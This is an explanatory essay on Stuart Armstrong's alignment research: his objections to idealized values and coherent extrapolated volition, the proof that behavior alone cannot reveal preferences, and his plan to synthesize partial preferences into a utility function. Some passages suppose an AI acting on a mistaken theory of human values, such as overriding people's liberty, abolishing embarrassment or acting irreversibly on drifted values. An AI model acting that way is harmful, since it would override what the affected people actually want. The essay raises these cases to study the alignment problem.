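# Stuart Armstrong on synthesizing human preferences instead of idealizing one theory

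## Why would an AI need a definition of human values?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of his work is on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Some proposals idealize a person's values, replacing their present ones with those they would hold after improvement, reflection or extrapolation. Armstrong argues that an AI should start from the preferences a person already has, including preferences about preferences, and combine them into a workable mix.

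Armstrong earned his doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in 2006 and worked in computational biochemistry before joining the institute in 2011, according to *Models of AI Safety*, a University of Saskatchewan notice for one of his talks. His doubts about idealization go back to a 2013 thought experiment, "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death". In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that behavior alone cannot reveal what a person wants. His "Research Agenda v0.9", of June 2019, describes how to synthesize human preferences into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

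Some safety proposals don't need a definition of human values. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explained that engineers could confine an AI to actions with little impact, or to answering questions, and still get useful work out of it. The definition matters for the more ambitious kind of AI he has in mind, one that acts freely and does the right thing because its goals are right.

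### Four ways to find out what someone wants

In 2018, Armstrong sorted the practical suggestions for finding a person's values into four groups. The first is to watch how people behave and assume that they mostly do what serves their goals. For example, when Garry Kasparov played chess against IBM's computer Deep Blue, he was presumably trying to win, rather than trying to lose and playing well by accident. The second is to believe what people say they value. The third is to use emotions such as regret, joy and surprise, since people tend to regret what they did not really want. The fourth is to specify an explicit procedure, such as leaving a philosopher in a real or simulated room for 500 years, and accept whatever values result.

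Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one of the explicit procedures. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would honor his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his "volition", and CEV extends this idea to humanity. Under CEV, an AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, where the resulting wishes agree.

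The example of Fred and the boxes adds only one fact to what Fred knows, but Yudkowsky's other conditions allow larger changes. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would look back on the plan in horror if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

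He also wanted to keep track of how far such a step goes. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation if someone explained it to him, while a long-distance one would leave him blankly uncomprehending. An AI might heed a distant future self's warning, but it should need much stronger grounds before carrying out that self's positive wishes. Agreement is not a headcount, either: a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. (By the end of the same essay Yudkowsky doubted whether these rules about influence belonged in the starting design.)

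Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten would override the rest, for example by keeping people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A fixed list would also make the morality of whoever wrote it permanent. Yudkowsky recalled how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he expected some normal practice of today to look just as bad later. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to identify such practices early. He also didn't think programmers deserved a larger vote than anyone else. He therefore designed CEV as a starting point, a process for working out what humanity would want built, which could replace itself or shut down if humanity would want that.

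### Why the methods come apart

In everyday life the four families mostly agree. Someone who regrets a purchase, for example, will probably say so and avoid buying the thing again. Armstrong compares this with a town where the weather is always either bright sun or a snowstorm. Barometric pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely correlated there that any one of them can serve as a measure of the weather. If the town also had rain, gray days or a meteor impact, these measurements would no longer match, because they measure different things.

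A powerful AI could put people in situations far from the ones in which anyone learned to treat words, choices or regrets as signs of value. People would want it to, since even a world without absolute poverty would be such a situation. Methods based on choices, statements, regret or coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might then give different answers. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask at that stage which method to follow, because picking the one that best matches human values in the new situation would take a further rule, and nobody can write that rule without an account of what human values are. He returned to a related problem in later work at Aligned AI, under the name "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explained that the concepts on which someone built a goal break down, as physicists' concept of the ether did.

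Methods for inferring people's preferences also fail in familiar settings. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, so an observer who assumed that baseball players play to win would have misread them. Politicians in a debate aren't expected to be fully candid, so their statements may not reveal what they want. An observer who took fear as a sign that people want to avoid something would misread those who buy tickets to frightening films.

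Most people handle such exceptions easily. An engineer who tried to add them one patch at a time would need a human to judge each time that the method had failed, and Armstrong thinks nobody can state that judgment precisely enough to program it. This argument is weaker now that language models imitate much of the everyday judgment that no one ever wrote down. He also objects that human judgments conflict and shift with circumstances. For example, some economists deny that mental illness exists, while psychiatrists and most laypeople are sure that it does. Even a machine that copied human judgment perfectly would therefore reproduce these conflicts.

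One reader objected that Armstrong was asking for too much coherence. The reader suggested that several imperfect methods, each failing in its own way, might represent a person better than any single theory, just as the average of fifty untrained guesses may beat one expert forecaster. Armstrong agreed that a blend could help, but replied that without a theory of what the methods are supposed to find, we have only a vague intuition to tell us when one of them has failed.

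The reply seems right about the forecasting comparison. Fifty guesses about an election can average out well, and anyone can check them against the result, but no later event will show which reading of a person's values was close. The reply is weaker against the practical worry behind the objection, that an AI forcefully pursuing one mistaken theory could do more damage than an AI hedging among several. Armstrong has also accepted that a partial theory might be enough if the people inside an idealizing procedure could work out the rest themselves, though he was less willing than Yudkowsky to count on them.

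### What behavior leaves open

An AI that learns by watching what people do still needs a theory of human values. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes a record of someone's actions and works out which goals would explain them. It has to assume something about how well the person pursues those goals. Researchers usually assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm cannot learn both the goals and the mistakes from behavior alone.

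Take Kasparov again. He lost his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue, and Kasparov (2017), in *Garry Kasparov*, a commentary for Fortune, recalled licking his wounds afterward. An observer who has only the moves can explain them in several ways:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
| --- | --- |
| To win | Very well, with some mistakes |
| To lose | As badly for that goal as the player above chooses well for winning |
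| Nothing at all | By producing these moves regardless of any goal |
| To make exactly the moves he made | With perfect rationality |

Every row predicts the same game. Kasparov's recollection of his wounds does not by itself show that he wanted to win, because it is just more behavior, and a man who wanted to lose and hide it could have written the same sentence.

The preprint *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) puts this into symbols. A reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner p turns the reward into a policy π, the full list of what the person does in every situation. An observer can establish only that p(R) = π. A reversed planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If it is given the opposite reward, the two reversals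 cancel: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The person who wants R and the anti-rational person who wants −R therefore behave identically in every situation. More data cannot tell them apart, because the argument already assumes the observer knows all of π. Any other reward also fits the behavior, given a planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

Acting on the wrong explanation could be about as harmful as possible. Regret measures this harm as the gap between the best possible score on the person's true reward and the score the AI achieves. The AI's score on R is always the negative of its score on −R, so its regret if R is true and its regret if −R is true add up to a fixed total, and at least one of them must be half of that total or more. For the most extreme choice of R, the total equals the maximum regret any policy could incur. An AI that knows only a person's behavior, even perfectly,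 therefore cannot guarantee that its regret will be less than half of that maximum.

Scientists usually break ties like this with Occam's razor, preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that yields the planner and the reward. If the player wants nothing, the program needs little beyond a routine that outputs his moves. If he wants exactly the moves he made, it needs a few more lines to score 1 for the move he makes and 0 for every other. The sensible explanation must also specify which moves were mistakes and how bad they were, so its program will probably be longer. Reversing that explanation adds only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the player's goal from its opposite.

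The claim about length is partly conjecture, because the proof assumes there is no short way to derive the facts about a person's mistakes from their behavior. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. The same referee thought the regret result added little to earlier work and that the real contribution was the point about simplicity. Another objected that the paper was about human irrationality but had no humans perform a task.

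A critic could object that human behavior presumably does come from something like wants and plans, so the shortest program for Kasparov's moves might contain his wish to win. The "wants nothing" explanation would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. Armstrong grants that this is possible, but answers that there would then have to be a simple way of computing someone's biases from their behavior, and that nobody has found one. Even if somebody did, the reversed explanation would be only a few symbols longer than the sensible one, and that difference depends on the programming language.

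When two theories in physics always make the same predictions, either works equally well, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Preferences are different because an AI is supposed to act on them. An assistant that believed Kasparov wanted to lose would do the opposite of one that believed he wanted to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker hand, which may seem less far-fetched than people who perversely seek defeat. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand can beat her. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and take his confident play as a sign that he does have them. Her call is rational under either explanation, even though her goals would be exact opposites in this hand.

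Looking inside Alice's head would help if it revealed a step that estimates the odds from the cards, or one that judges Bob's manner. But someone would first have to decide that a certain pattern in her brain means "estimate from the cards". Friends who had watched her play on other nights could probably tell what she wanted, but they would be relying on many assumptions about how people work.

### Normative assumptions

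Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They are choices about what counts as a person's preference, and observation doesn't settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's point that statements about what is never imply statements about what ought to be. Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. His reaction is evidence about his goals only when combined with an assumption. If we assume that embarrassment is a sign of failing to get what one wanted, the reaction suggests that he wanted to spell the word correctly. An AI that took this assumption too literally might try to abolish embarrassment.

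People disagree about how many assumptions an AI would need to learn a person's values from behavior. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the result, a commenter argued that a few obvious constraints would solve most of the problem. A man who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich has shown that he did not prefer to stab himself, and a modest number of such cases would rule out huge numbers of absurd goals. Armstrong replied that any particular absurdity is easy to rule out, but that many others, still simpler than the truth, would remain. Anyone who gave enough examples to exclude them all would have written out the person's values by hand. He did not conclude that learning from behavior is hopeless, and he described his 2019 agenda as a way of spelling out the assumptions that would make it work.

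Armstrong asked to see the constraints written out, and suspected that they would look trickier the more explicit they became. The commenter then sketched a test: gather examples of what people do and do not do, and score each pairing of planner and reward partly by how well it predicts them. The commenter admitted that it was unclear how to choose the negative examples or how to formalize any of the examples, so the sketch does not settle how many constraints are needed. Both accepted that at least one is. People agree fairly well about when someone is being irrational or is upset at having failed, and the assumptions can draw on that agreement.

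CEV also needs assumptions about which of a person's attitudes are values and which are flaws. Before an AI can extrapolate Fred, it has to treat his belief that hatred is wrong as part of the person he wishes to be, and his hatred as the flaw to reduce. Fred's behavior is also consistent with the opposite reading, and an AI that adopted that reading would extrapolate a different man. Armstrong chooses to look for preferences in the judgments people make inside their mental models of the world, at the moment they make them.

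## How could idealizing a person's values produce values that person rejects?

Armstrong's preference for present judgments goes back to a short story about himself. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) objected mainly to the extrapolation in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He saw no reason to trust humanity's extrapolated values or his own. In the story, a man who can control his own motives keeps changing them to become what he currently regards as a better person. Each new version of him gets a number.

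| Self | His reason for changing | What he changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong 1 | He wants to be more altruistic. | He comes to value other humans more. |
| Armstrong 2 | He is more altruistic now, and wants to go further. | He becomes a perfect utilitarian toward humans, and cares more about animals. |
| Armstrong 3 | He wonders why humans should count for more than animals. | He cares equally about all sentient creatures. |
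| Armstrong 4 | Sentience has no clear definition and seems an arbitrary place to stop. | He cares about all living things. |
| Armstrong 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living. | He values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. |
| Armstrong 6 | Anything might be beautiful to the right observer. | He values everything. |
| Armstrong 7 | Animals eat other animals and destroy valuable rocks. | He tries to destroy all life and create a world of stasis for the objects that remain. |

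Many people admire the first changes. From Armstrong 3 to Armstrong 6, each self finds the limit of his concern vague or arbitrary and extends it. By the end he cares about everything, so living things have no special claim on him and do a lot of damage. Each self chooses the next one, but nobody asks Armstrong 1 whether he accepts the result.

Armstrong thinks your ideal self may well act rightly, but that you can't rely on its choice of what to become next, especially after several rounds of idealization. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he added that there is nothing wrong with wanting to be an idealized version of yourself, because that version is still pretty close to you. But if that version becomes its own ideal, and the result does the same, the final version may be far from you.

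Armstrong claims only that such value drift is possible. Other chains of value changes might end with someone who cares only about reducing suffering, or about nothing at all, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. He concludes that his initial values should prevail whenever they conflict badly with the extrapolated ones. That seems a reasonable precaution if an AI will act irreversibly on the extrapolated values, but the possibility of disaster doesn't show that idealizing values is usually worse than leaving them alone.

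### Does it matter that the last self grew out of the first?

Armstrong doesn't think Armstrong 7's values deserve respect just because they came from Armstrong 1's. A torturer could probably get him to accept any system of values, and those values would also have come from his own. A defender of CEV might answer that torture is different, because Armstrong 1 would want to follow the path that leads to Armstrong 7. Armstrong replies that now he knows where the path ends, he wants a different one. Becoming more altruistic, touching his own motives, and growing and learning all sound good to him, but if they lead to Armstrong 7, he has to give up at least one of them, and he isn't sure which.

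Yudkowsky's later account of extrapolation addresses the torture case. According to *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped found, a pill that makes you think murder is right does not make murder right. What is right for you depends on extrapolating the mind you have now. The extrapolation should also use conditions you would endorse to separate valid arguments from things that merely change your mind, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. A torturer's methods would presumably not meet those conditions.

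Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. Their values would have needed some way to improve, but adopting whatever people believed a thousand years later would not have been enough, because by then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. On this account, a change is progress if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

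These conditions exclude torture more easily than they exclude the seven steps. Armstrong 5 hasn't been drugged; he thinks about viruses, finds an argument convincing and acts on it. A designer would therefore have to decide whether his standards of argument count or only Armstrong 1's. If Armstrong 1's standards apply throughout, the chain probably stops early, and Armstrong 1's present attitudes already limit the outcome in much the way Armstrong wants. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether present attitudes may judge only the arguments along the way or also the values those arguments lead to.

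Armstrong's remarks in the interview suggest that he wants to allow some changes to his values and rule out others. He said that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, but that other possible future Stuarts are saints whose preferences he might endorse. He needs criteria for choosing among them, and at least some of those criteria have to come from what he values now.

### Which step is the mistake?

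Readers of Armstrong's post on the forum LessWrong tried to find the faulty step. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague a request to preserve the rest of a person's values. Another objected to Armstrong 4, arguing that sentience may have no sharp boundary, but that doesn't make all living things equally sentient, and that this self should look for a way to measure how much each creature counts. A third accepted everything up to Armstrong 6 and objected only to the last step, arguing that valuing everything is different from valuing everything equally, so Armstrong 7 still has to justify the destruction. Armstrong replied that the example only illustrated a general idea and that readers could substitute their own example of value drift.

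Armstrong is right that the general idea doesn't depend on rocks. But the answer also makes the idea hard to test, because refuting one chain doesn't refute the others. To worry someone who would idealize carefully, he needs at least one chain in which every step holds up under scrutiny, and this one probably doesn't qualify.

Yudkowsky replied in the thread by imagining that he shows the seven steps to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI records the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule that prohibits it. Another reader continued the scene. The programmer admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks for the general rule that distinguishes safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

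It is hard to write a rule that stops the chain without stopping much else. One reader proposed that "applause lights", words like "altruism" that win approval whatever they mean, should never generalize automatically. Someone would still have to decide which generalizations are automatic rather than thoughtful. A ban on extending concern to new kinds of beings would stop the chain almost at once, but a slaveholder following it could never have changed his mind about slavery. A rule that let concern spread to all sentient creatures and no further would suit many readers, mainly because it builds in what they already believe. An AI might instead learn from thousands of negative examples with no explicit rule, as language models already learn many other things. People would then have to label which extrapolations had gone wrong, and they would judge by their present values.

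### Should the first self have a veto?

A smarter self might catch the error without any rule. One commenter pointed out that CEV is supposed to increase intelligence at each stage, and that Armstrong 5's plan to value "all worthwhile things" amounts to valuing whatever is valuable. Armstrong 1 would notice that this is circular, so Armstrong 5 should be even more likely to. This is a good objection to the story as written, but it is weaker against a version that reaches the same values without circular reasoning. Greater intelligence helps an agent find contradictions, and caring for rocks isn't contradictory. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) accepts that we can imagine perfectly coherent agents who want to maximize suffering or eat bricks.

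As a second safeguard, the same commenter suggested that Armstrong 2 present his arguments to Armstrong 1, and that the process continue only if Armstrong 1 accepted them. Another reader proposed a stricter version, in which the AI works out everything that would follow from a change, including all later changes, and drops the change if the present person dislikes the result. That reader acknowledged that a profoundly racist person would never accept a version of their values that wasn't racist. As a compromise, the AI could limit the chain to two or three steps, and the person's idealized self could raise or lower the limit later.

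Lukas Gloor, who also commented, thought Armstrong 1 should have no say in the conclusion until he had gone through the arguments. He imagined a white man in the 18th century who refuses rights to black people because he thinks women would get them next. Similarly, Armstrong 1's own values might already imply things he would find more absurd than Armstrong 7's plans. Gloor was virtually certain that the seven steps had gone wrong, but he based this on the reasoning at each step, not on how strange the ending was.

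Going through the arguments may change the person's values. No human brain can hold all knowledge, as a later commenter noted, so an AI has to choose what to tell a person and in what order. A hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would work on him too may call it brainwashing, though he would call it insight after reading it. An idealization that counts only his view after reading would ignore his earlier objection.

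Children might also reject their future values. A reader, Vratko Polak, imagined children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve the "problem of growing up". Armstrong replied that the Future of Humanity Institute had considered whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow "superbabies" with adult intelligence and children's preferences. Another commenter thought the conflict was partly an illusion, because adults often worry about jobs and money to keep the life they enjoyed as children.

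The comparison shows that someone can be wrong to reject their later values, but not that the later self is right. We judge the case as adults, and adults approve of adult values much as Armstrong 7 approves of his. Carlsmith thinks such approval is too easy to get, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing too.

Yudkowsky's rule that a distant self's warnings count for more than its wishes would also restrain Armstrong 7. Yudkowsky considered an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. He thought an AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but probably shouldn't encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather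 than guess. By analogy, Armstrong 7 might win some protection for rocks, but his plan to destroy all life would need far stronger support. The analogy is imperfect because Yudkowsky's long-distance cases are incomprehensible to the present self, whereas Armstrong 1 can understand Armstrong 7 perfectly well and still reject him.

### What if everyone ends up in the same few places?

In the same thread, Armstrong suggested looking at the attractors of the CEV process, the sets of values at which extrapolation settles. If there are few of them, the process determines the outcome more than the person's initial values do. A reader replied that having few attractors might instead mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong then asked him to suppose there were ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors. There would be no single true morality for everyone to discover, yet an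 average of ten billion starting points would lead to each attractor. Armstrong considered such a process clearly flawed.

A commenter called gjm disagreed. Optimization procedures usually have a limited set of acceptable end points, even with infinitely many starting points, and gjm saw no reason to count it against CEV if the same were true there. Another commenter added that morality might allow several alternatives, in which case a thousand attractors wouldn't refute it.

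We can't settle this just by counting attractors. When a thousand people estimate a long sum and then work it out carefully, we want their answers to converge. But if they loved different things and careful reflection left them all loving the same three, we would want to know why they stopped loving the others. People's values differ partly because of factual errors, which a good process should remove, and partly because people care about different things. Armstrong's argument applies to the differences that would remain after those errors were corrected.

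### Thinking for ten thousand years

In 2019 Armstrong raised the same worry about AI safety plans that hand key decisions to an idealized copy of someone, perhaps after it has thought for ten thousand years. Supporters had told him that any safe AI would require a lot of thinking, so delegating that thinking could not be wrong. He replied that thinking can mean solving a specific problem or changing one's own values. He would be fairly comfortable if ten copies of himself spent a subjective week each on ten theorems and returned proofs or counterexamples. But he thought that asking what a copy would do after pondering morality for ten thousand years was very likely to cause value drift. For cases in between, he suggested looking at how long the copy thinks, what kind of problem it has and how much it can send back.

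Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked why anyone needed to solve the problem of drift now, since the idealized self could spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift in later ones. Dai was more worried about those first years, because a person thinking alone for even a few years would likely go crazy, and wanted to know how to set up a healthy society of simulated people.

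Armstrong doubted that the copies would succeed, and he barely trusted himself to do so. He had recently found problems in such plans that their supporters had not expected, and he thought the simulation would have failed if one of those supporters had gone into it. Researchers in the ordinary world also have colleagues, institutions and a surrounding culture to keep them grounded. He pointed out that nobody would propose locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, but people accept much the same plan when it involves a simulation. Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part, but expected the real world to become quite alien fairly soon and to put its own pressure on people's values, so a well-built virtual environment might be the safer place to think.

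Dai's proposal works only if the copies prevent drift before drifting far themselves. This is more plausible for a community over two years than for one person over two hundred. It also makes the comparison fairer, because people outside the simulation don't keep their values fixed either.

Another commenter asked what the alternative was, since deciding after less thought has its own risks, and suggested running many copies with slightly different starting conditions, for anything from a week to ten thousand years, and checking how far they agreed before looking at their answers. Agreement among the copies would be reassuring, although Armstrong had treated agreement as a warning sign in his argument about attractors. The two views are compatible because small accidents, such as what a copy had for breakfast, shouldn't affect where it ends up, but large differences between people's values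 should.

### The easiest way to be consistent

Someone who learned that the order of arguments could change their values would probably dislike that, and might keep reflecting until their values were stable. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised their preferences and their preferences about those preferences until the two agree. One reader of the 2013 post thought reflective equilibrium was safer than extrapolated volition. In the seven steps, lower-level desires keep changing to match a higher-level wish for altruism. On the way to reflective equilibrium, the higher-level wish can change too, so the person may need to change much less overall.

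In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong objected that the easiest preferences to bring into equilibrium are flat or very simple ones. A person who is indifferent to everything has no preferences that could conflict. A person who wants only paperclips, and wants to go on wanting only paperclips, is also consistent. Someone with a messy human brain can therefore become more consistent by dropping whatever preferences don't fit. Armstrong thinks the risk of losing valuable preferences far outweighs any gain in simplicity or elegance. He also repeated his point about attractors, that if minds with very different preferences all reach similar equilibria, the procedure is discarding details of the people it started from.

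This is a strong objection to using consistency as the only test. Most people who favor reflective equilibrium also begin with a person's considered judgments and try to keep as many as they can. They still have to decide how much added consistency would justify giving up a judgment the person cares about, and the idea of equilibrium doesn't provide a way to decide that.

As a remedy, Armstrong suggested in the interview that a person could aim to be what their present self and each successive idealized self would all think good, rather than only what the latest self approves of. Compassion would then have to keep roughly the meaning it had for the person who first wanted more of it.

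### Who chooses the ideal?

Carlsmith also distrusts the end points of idealization, but his argument is different. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, and asks what could make one way of idealizing the correct one.

One way to idealize someone's values is to give the person full information. Carlsmith imagines that this would take a brain the size of a galaxy. The resulting version of himself, "galaxy Joe," shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe tells him that creating a world full of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has gone wrong, and he doubts that the facts alone decide it.

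Basing the choice of method on the person's present attitudes instead may not settle it, because people are often as torn about how to improve themselves as about everything else. It also isn't obvious why a person's wishes about their desires should outrank the desires themselves. And if their present choice of method were final, they couldn't be wrong about it. Carlsmith thinks a person may question a method because they would lose something they cherish. Armstrong responds this way when he sees where the seven steps lead. Asking the idealized self to choose the method is circular.

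Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has automatic authority. He treats them all as possible advisers, and his present self decides whether to listen. He doesn't adopt Armstrong's rule that present values take priority in a large conflict, because he thinks our present selves are ignorant and foolish too. If nearly all the plausible versions of him agreed on something, he would be inclined to defer to them, though with less confidence as their values became more alien.

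In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggested idealizing in "baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith found this reasonable. Armstrong's seven selves meet that condition, since each approves of his successor. But the commenter expected the first few steps to fix obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction, and the method to quickly lose its value after that.

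Carlsmith's doubts about present attitudes are also a difficulty for Armstrong. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, and that wish is as much a part of his present values as his horror at Armstrong 7. An AI that ignored the wish would disregard something he cares about, but if it followed only that wish, the chain that led to Armstrong 7 could begin again.

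## How would the synthesis turn conflicting preferences into one utility function?

An AI that respected both Armstrong 1's wish to be more altruistic and his horror at Armstrong 7 would need a way to weigh them against each other. Armstrong published his first attempt at a method in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He thought people had been trying to settle such conflicts too elegantly. Hedonic utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by their pleasure minus their pain. An AI could apply it to anything, but only because the theory ignores most of what people value. Philosophers who write about the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, analyze a tiny part of what an AI would have to decide.

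Armstrong would settle for a complete synthesis that is adequate. An adequate synthesis must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and every strong value must strongly influence the result unless the person's other values strongly conflict with it. The same applies to strong meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Hedonic utilitarianism fails the condition about strong values for almost everyone. Many mixtures of values might be adequate, so Armstrong felt free to write one down and improve it later. The 2019 agenda is his fuller version.

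### Finding the pieces

The synthesis starts from partial preferences. A partial preference is a judgment inside a person's mental model that one situation is better than another in one respect, with all else held fixed. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of someone deciding whether to run or walk. Their model might include how tired they are and how they would look running, or it might contain only the monster behind them. Either model leaves out the rest of the world. Treating such judgments as preferences is a normative assumption, and it gets around the proof about behavior because it relies on what happens inside the person's head.

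*One-step hypothetical preferences* makes this more precise. A mental model has variables, and a state fixes some of them and leaves the others open. A function J compares two states, with J(a, b) = −J(b, a). Its sign shows which state the person prefers, and its size is the weight the AI gives that preference when combining it with others.

One reader objected that a person might prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which seems to reverse the sign of J for the same two states. Armstrong replied that the preference depends on circumstances. The reader accepted this, but worried that if a condition was easy to miss in such a simple example, others would go unnoticed. An AI that missed the condition would treat the two preferences as conflicting when they aren't, and might trade them off.

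The AI also has to connect the variables in someone's head to things in the world. Armstrong would test each proposed connection by how well it predicts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagined a researcher who thinks a certain pattern of brain activity means hunger. If the pattern appears only during sex, it doesn't predict when the person will eat, and the researcher should change the label. The concepts don't need precise definitions. Armstrong can't give one for "cinema", but he is sure that an open patch of the Sahara with no seats, sound or projector isn't a cinema.

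At any moment a person has only a few of their preferences in mind. To fill the gaps, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, short imagined questions that reveal a preference without leading the person far from their present state of mind. An example is "If explorers found a living tribe of Neanderthals today, should the Neanderthals have human rights?" Instead of asking every question, the AI would estimate how the person would react to each one if no other question had influenced them first.

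The questioning has to be brief because it changes people. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) thought an AI could ask someone one or perhaps two questions about a violin before their attitude to it changed and tainted later answers. A reader wondered whether the tainted answers might be the early ones. People often judge better after some thought, so Armstrong's rule protects them from manipulation but also records some snap judgments. He also expects the answers to contradict each other depending on how the questions are worded, and would treat the pattern of contradictions as information.

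Some answers combine several judgments. One person asked whether to save a holy relic or a human life might make a single comparison and conclude that no object with only sentimental value is worth a life. Another might reason through several considerations before answering. *Simple and composite partial preferences* distinguishes these cases, and the AI should break the second kind of answer into its parts because it could otherwise count the same consideration twice.

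Armstrong gives less weight to judgments about extreme situations, even when the person making them feels certain. He asked his interviewer to imagine that someone had created a subspecies of humans who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy slavery. We normally condemn slavery partly because slaves are coerced, and we expect people to enjoy what they want at least somewhat. Neither holds in this case, so even a confident answer may be weak evidence of what the person values. The designer chooses to discount such judgments, and someone with firm views on these cases might reasonably object.

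### From narrow judgments to general ones

An AI could match every judgment a person has made and still be unable to infer what they want in a new situation, so it has to group similar partial preferences and generalize them. For example, a wish to see a film with a particular friend on a particular day becomes part of a broader view about films and company, and fear of a mugging in one alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.

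When a concept doesn't extend well to a strange future, the AI can look at what people associate with it. People who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and each of those ideas extends better than "natural" does. The AI would also correct factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to bring happiness and respect, the AI would keep those wishes but steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither.

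In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong suggested that standard machine learning could do the generalizing. A reader replied that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and he didn't see how machine learning could solve this. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged to the earlier step of connecting concepts to the world. That is a more sensible place for the problem, but it remains unsolved.

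In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, another reader objected that the plan had too many hand-designed parts, and compared it with early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features before large models with more computing power did better. In the interview, Armstrong answered this kind of objection by arguing that nobody can check a reading of someone's values against a known right answer. More data therefore can't show whether the program has oversimplified, and somebody has to decide in advance how much simplification to allow. This seems right, but it justifies making by hand only the choices that data can't settle, and large models could still do much of the work of finding and grouping preferences.

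### Why aim for a utility function?

Human preferences don't form a utility function, but Armstrong wants to turn them into one, mainly for stability rather than elegance. Suppose someone would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse. They will eventually notice that they are going in circles and stop, but what they end up eating depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects similar pressures to act on anyone who can edit their own mind. He would rather choose a good utility function at the start than let preferences drift until they happen to become consistent. Utility functions are also easier to move to another agent or a new situation than other kinds of goals.

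Lucas Perry, the interviewer, pointed out that a person might want their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. Armstrong answered that a utility function could include that order. It can even represent strict obedience to rules, by assigning 1 to obeying all of them and 0 to breaking any.

This flexibility means that requiring a utility function rules out very little. But it also weakens the argument from stability, because utility functions can represent even fickle behavior, so having one doesn't make anyone's values stable. The stability comes from building one function from the person's preferences at a particular time and having the AI keep to it.

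### Bacon or slimness

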